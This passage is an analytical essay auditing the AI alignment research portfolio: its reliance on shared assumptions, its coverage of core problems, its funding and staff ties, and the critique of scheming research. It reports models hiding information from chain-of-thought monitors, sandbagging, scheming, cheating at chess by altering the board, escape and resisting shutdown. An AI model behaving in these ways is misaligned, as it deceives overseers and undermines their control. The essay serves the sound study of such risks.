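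The next table shows how far each of seven agendas depends on four assumptions. "Needs" means the agenda would mostly fail if the assumption were false, and "may need" means that part of the work would fail or that the theory of change is ambiguous. These are one reader's judgements, and another reader would change some of them.

| Agenda | Listings | Estimated FTEs | Future AI resembles today's language models | Models learn roughly human concepts | Written reasoning reflects real reasoning | Deceiving people at the first attempt is hard |
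|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | 18 | 500+ | needs | needs | may need | needs |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 | needs | needs | – | – |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 | needs | may need | – | – |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 | may need | – | may need | – |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 17 | 10–100 | needs | – | needs | – |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI | 5 | 10–100 | – | – | – | – |
| High-Actuation Spaces | 7 | 1–10 | – | – | – | – |

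Control researchers already assume the model is untrustworthy, so their ideas could apply to other kinds of AI, although their experiments use language models. Guaranteed-Safe AI has no entry in the four columns, but its researchers assume that someone can write an accurate formal specification and an accurate model of the world, because they want an AI system whose outputs provably satisfy the specification.

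To find how much of the portfolio depends on each assumption, the analyst adds up the listings or FTEs of the agendas that need it and divides by the total for all seven agendas. The seven have 146 listings and 868 FTEs, using the middle of each FTE range and 500 for iterative alignment. In the table below, the lower figure counts only agendas marked "needs", and the higher one also counts those marked "may need".

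| Assumption that turns out to be false | Listings lost | Staff whose work is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI resembles today's language models | 77–92% | 90–93% |
| Models learn roughly human concepts | 42–65% | 66–84% |
| Written reasoning reflects real reasoning | 12–39% | 6–67% |
| Deceiving people at the first attempt is hard | 12% | 58% |

The rows can't be added together, because an agenda that needs three assumptions appears in three rows.

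The dependence on language models is the most reliable result. Leaving out iterative alignment, whose size is so uncertain, lowers the share of work that depends on them only to 73 percent of the listings and 76 percent of the staff. The result is also consistent with Arb's full list, where evaluations, interpretability and black-box work on current models make up almost four-fifths of the listings.

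The range for written reasoning, 6 to 67 percent of the staff, is far less useful. It is this wide mostly because the theory of change for iterative alignment contains the word "maybe". An analyst could narrow it by asking post-training staff whether they would work differently if they could not trust a model's written reasoning.

The second row includes post-training and sparse coding, which use very different techniques but both need models to learn concepts that resemble human ones. Arb's reviewers put the two in different sections, and their approach labels would not show the connection.

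"Lost" sometimes overstates the damage, since a method designed for language models might partly transfer to another kind of neural network. An analyst who expects half of it to transfer can count half its share as lost. It is also better to report an assumption's probability of being false and the share that depends on it separately than to multiply them. A 20 percent chance of losing 77 percent of the portfolio has about the same expected loss as a certain loss of 15 percent, but the certain loss would be much easier to survive.

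### Evidence about written reasoning

Researchers have written most openly about the third of the four assumptions. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak (2025), an OpenAI researcher, gives two reasons to think that these steps are informative in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have to write down their reasoning to solve difficult tasks, and models struggle to hide information in it even when told to.

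Korbak also lists four developments that could make the assumption false. Models' reasoning could drift away from readable English. Developers could train directly on the reasoning, which would reward a model for making it look good. Training on other things could have the same effect indirectly. Developers could also switch to systems that reason in internal vectors instead of text. This switch would make future AI less like today's language models, so it could falsify the first and third assumptions together.

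Even without these changes, the written steps are an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak and colleagues, points out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could remove this way of observing a model's reasoning. The warning carries some weight because the Forum's own members are among the companies that would apply the commercial pressure.

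Experimental results are mixed and easy to misreport. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a test question, for example by hiding it in the question's metadata. The models often switched to the hinted answer. One passage of the paper reports that their written reasoning mentioned the hint in 20 to 30 percent of cases, while another reports that it failed to mention the hint in 20 to 30 percent. The first figure would mean that a monitor usually misses the real reason for an answer, and the second that it usually catches it. An analyst estimating the probability of the assumption should take the figure from the original experiment.

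### Which problems the agendas address

An analyst can also ask which dangers the field is working on and which it neglects. Arb's reviewers classified the agendas they reviewed using 13 core problems adapted from David Dalrymple's list, and the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website counts the agendas under each problem.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
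| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Very different goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals, such as acquiring resources | 8 |
| A contained AI might escape | 8 |
| An AI has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| The transition to advanced AI should be fair | 4 |
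| Human-like minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| People can't negotiate with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| The necessary plans may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The coding is good for finding where there is little research, but it is much weaker evidence that a problem is well covered. Arb Research explains that the coding is the reviewers' "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. An agenda with almost no chance of success therefore counts as much as a promising one.

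An agenda with one researcher also counts as much as one with 200. Six agendas address an AI's reasons to resist correction, not far below the eight that address escape. But the reviewers give staff estimates for only four of the six, and those four have an estimated 8 to 35 FTEs in total, less than the 50 to 100 for sparse coding alone.

Some of the gaps come from the coding. The reviewers list no problems for control or for lie and deception detectors, although both are meant to deal with models that deceive their supervisors, so 26 is probably too low. They also list none for iterative alignment, so the table doesn't show what the field's largest group of people is trying to solve.

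The zero in the last row also needs careful interpretation. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. Researchers on debate want to help people evaluate things they could not check alone, so a second coder might reasonably say that debate addresses plans too complex to check. The problem on Dalrymple's list also concerns "pivotal processes", meaning actions decisive enough to avert catastrophe, and someone who thinks that safety will come from many ordinary improvements may see no need for such a plan.

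According to the website, the list reflects one view of the field. If everyone who shares that view has overlooked a danger, the list will have no row for it, and nobody will notice that no agenda addresses it. Coding the same agendas against a second list, written by people who disagree with the first, would reveal some omissions, but not those common to both lists.

Coverage figures are more informative when read alongside the assumption audit. The reviewers say that four of the seven audited agendas address the problem of human supervisors being fooled: sparse coding, reverse engineering, chain-of-thought monitoring and Guaranteed-Safe AI. The first three all depend on future AI resembling today's language models. If it doesn't, only Guaranteed-Safe AI is left, and it accounts for 5 of the four agendas' 99 listings.

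### What connects the groups

Ties between people matter because they reduce how much one can learn from agreement. Suppose n groups estimate the same quantity equally well, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent groups. Ten groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 they are worth 3.6, and no number of groups could be worth more than 5. Nobody has measured ρ for alignment research, but an analyst can record the ties that would raise it.

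The field's philanthropic money comes mostly from a few donors, who also pay for much of the training for new researchers. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that a close-knit group of donors linked to effective altruism funds programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Such strict selection gives mentors a lot of influence over who enters the field.

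No one knows whether the programmes also change what people believe. A forum post, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 of them, which together have cost at least $70 million. None had published results for a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. A programme's graduates may think alike because it taught them to, or because it admitted people who already did.

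**Staff.** People who move between employers can connect organisations that look separate in a list of funders. METR is an example. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, according to Transformer, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI and now leads safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These moves connect two evaluators, a lab, a government body and the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving. As of late 2024, METR had not recently received money from Coefficient Giving, so grant records alone would make it look more independent.

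Many alignment researchers work in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some live with or date one another. This geographic concentration is easy to record from office addresses, but it is weak evidence of shared error unless there is some sign that neighbours influence one another's conclusions.

**Models and access.** If many studies use the same few models, a quirk of one model can appear in many papers and look like a general fact about AI. A prominent paper on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, reported that five models from four companies were capable of scheming. Outsiders can't examine the most capable closed models as their developers can. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry, although access varies within companies and some employees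 report having little more than academics do.

Companies also influence which results other researchers see. In Transformer, an unnamed former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this affects which projects people are willing to start. This is one person's account of one company, but if it is accurate, the same omissions affect all outside researchers who rely on OpenAI's papers.

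To compare ties over time, the analyst can make a table with a row for each organisation and columns for its main funders, its leaders' previous employers, its staff's training programmes, its city, the models it tests and the labs that give it access. For each column, the share of pairs of organisations that have a tie is a rough measure of how connected they are. The columns should stay separate because two groups that test the same model share a more direct source of error than two groups in the same city.

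### The argument over insularity

Transformer argues that AI safety researchers escaped the slowness of academia by building a separate system for training, funding and publishing, but lost outside scrutiny by doing so. As a result, it contends, ideas get too little examination and research gathers in a few small clusters. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also largely pays for the community the article criticises, so this interest would more likely have softened the argument than strengthened it.

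The article describes several ways a community can come to admit mainly people who resemble its members. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. People who want to join the AI Alignment Forum have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

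This is good evidence that barriers exist, but the article relies on interviews and examples. It doesn't measure how often outsiders get in, or whether insiders reach different conclusions from comparable people elsewhere.

#### Hendrycks on interpretability

The sharpest criticism is of mechanistic interpretability, which includes reverse engineering. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders "and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks also advises xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer.

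Arb's entries allow a rough check. Of the 11 interpretability agendas that list particular funders, eight list Anthropic, Coefficient Giving or both. So do 14 of the 16 black-box entries that list particular funders. These two funders are common throughout experimental alignment research, and the entries give no sign that interpretability depends on them unusually heavily. But the entries don't include amounts or show who started the surge, so Hendrycks could still be right about the cause.

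Language model researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe offered a more mundane explanation in a 2024 paper quoted in Transformer. They joked that students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and there is free pizza. If they are right, a topic can grow because it suits everyone involved, even if no leader or funder has a strong opinion about it.

#### Scheming and ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The comparison is useful here because the ape researchers used different methods. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to the chimpanzee Washoe, David Premack taught the chimpanzee Sarah to use tokens, and Francine Patterson taught signs to the gorilla Koko. By 1978 many linguists and primatologists thought they were close to a breakthrough.

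Ape language researchers worked with different animals and systems of communication, but they made the same errors, relying on striking anecdotes without asking how often the same behaviour would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for a positive result, recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

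Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in scheming research. They argue that many claims depend on anecdotes, studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, the theory is unclear, and researchers describe results in exaggerated terms. In one study of sandbagging, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did. A model that simply follows instructions would do the same. In another study, reasoning models playing chess sometimes cheated by altering the board. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to do so in 74 percent of games, but object that the study defined a hack so broadly that a merely unexpected move could count.

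They add that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, and that these authors all belong to a close-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. They don't measure the overlap, but an analyst could do so by listing who wrote each paper on scheming and calculating what share of the papers have an author in common with another. Even a high share would show only that the authors could have influenced one another.

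Summerfield and colleagues were judging the evidence available in mid-2025. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems, and they acknowledge that some studies already use good controls. They work for the largest organisation on McAleese's 2025 list of the field, and Arb's reviewers cite their criticism in the entries for deception and sandbagging evaluations. People inside the field found this possible blind spot and other insiders publicised it, which counts against the strongest version of the charge that the field is insular.

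### In defence of agreement

Close ties let researchers share unfinished results and recruit quickly, and Transformer itself accepts that insularity can be efficient. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere, and that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. If powerful AI arrives soon, a slower and more varied field might produce its corrections too late. This is a reason to accept some correlated error, but it doesn't reduce the correlation.

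People may also agree because the evidence is good. Most alignment researchers study language models because these are the most capable general systems available for experiments, and any reasonable portfolio would include them. In the calculation with ten approaches, the assumption was true 80 percent of the time, so a sensible funder would give most of the money to approaches that depended on it. The calculation supports funding some independent approaches, but it doesn't support dividing the money equally.

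Research priorities also change. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, and announced that it was giving them lower priority. Late that year, Transformer reported that the company was effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Neel Nanda and colleagues there argued for what they called a pragmatic vision, which the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety describes as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely. The review estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs now work this way.

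The team had invested heavily in the method and still published evidence against it, which groupthink would have made difficult. But a field can correct itself often without testing its shared assumptions, and this change left the most widely shared one in place. Pragmatic interpretability depends less on understanding a whole model, but it still depends on future AI resembling today's language models. In the audit, the researchers would move out of the sparse coding row but remain among the 77 percent.

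### Telling justified agreement from a blind spot

One way to look for shared errors is to compare how much research tests an assumption with how much relies on it. Judging by their titles, at least 8 of the 17 listings under chain-of-thought monitoring test whether written reasoning is reliable or whether models can evade a monitor. These researchers know what could make their agenda fail and are testing for it, so if they continue to trust written reasoning, their agreement deserves some weight. Far fewer people are questioning whether future AI will resemble today's language models. The agenda that does so most directly, High-Actuation Spaces, has 7 listings and at most 10 FTEs.

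Part of this difference is unavoidable, since nobody can experiment on a kind of AI that doesn't exist. Researchers could still watch for early signs of change, such as the four developments that Korbak lists. The Frontier Model Forum recommends developing standards to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and using those standards in decisions about development and deployment. If such a measure fell from one generation of models to the next but just as many people relied on written reasoning, that would suggest inertia.

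If researchers are following the evidence, work on a topic should fall after bad results and rise after good ones. Sparse coding had 44 listings in the year when Google DeepMind gave it lower priority. Repeating the search a year or two later, with the same categories, would show whether others had reduced their work or had answered the criticism with better results. If they had done neither, funding or habit would be the more likely explanation for the continued work. Papers take months to write, so listings from the first few months after a result are weak evidence.

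Training programmes could separate the influence of the community from the selection of like-minded people by following up applicants who narrowly missed admission. If those applicants later choose the same topics and hold the same views about future AI as people who were narrowly admitted, the programme probably didn't create the agreement among its graduates. If the two groups differ, the programme probably influenced its graduates, although what they learned may have been correct.

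An analyst could also remove authors' names and institutions from a set of results and ask qualified people with few ties to the field what they conclude, such as academics who study language processing or research groups in China. Agreement between them and researchers in the field would be the best sign that the evidence is persuasive. Disagreement would need more investigation, because insiders sometimes know things that the papers leave out.

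The ape research suggests a more direct way to test individual claims, which is to change whatever the sceptics think is producing the result. Summerfield and colleagues propose replacing a threatening scenario with a harmless one that has the same structure. A model that wavers between obeying a shutdown command and finishing its task might waver just as much between recommending two desserts when its instructions conflict. If it does, the original finding is about contradictory instructions. If it resists only the shutdown, the worried researchers have better evidence.
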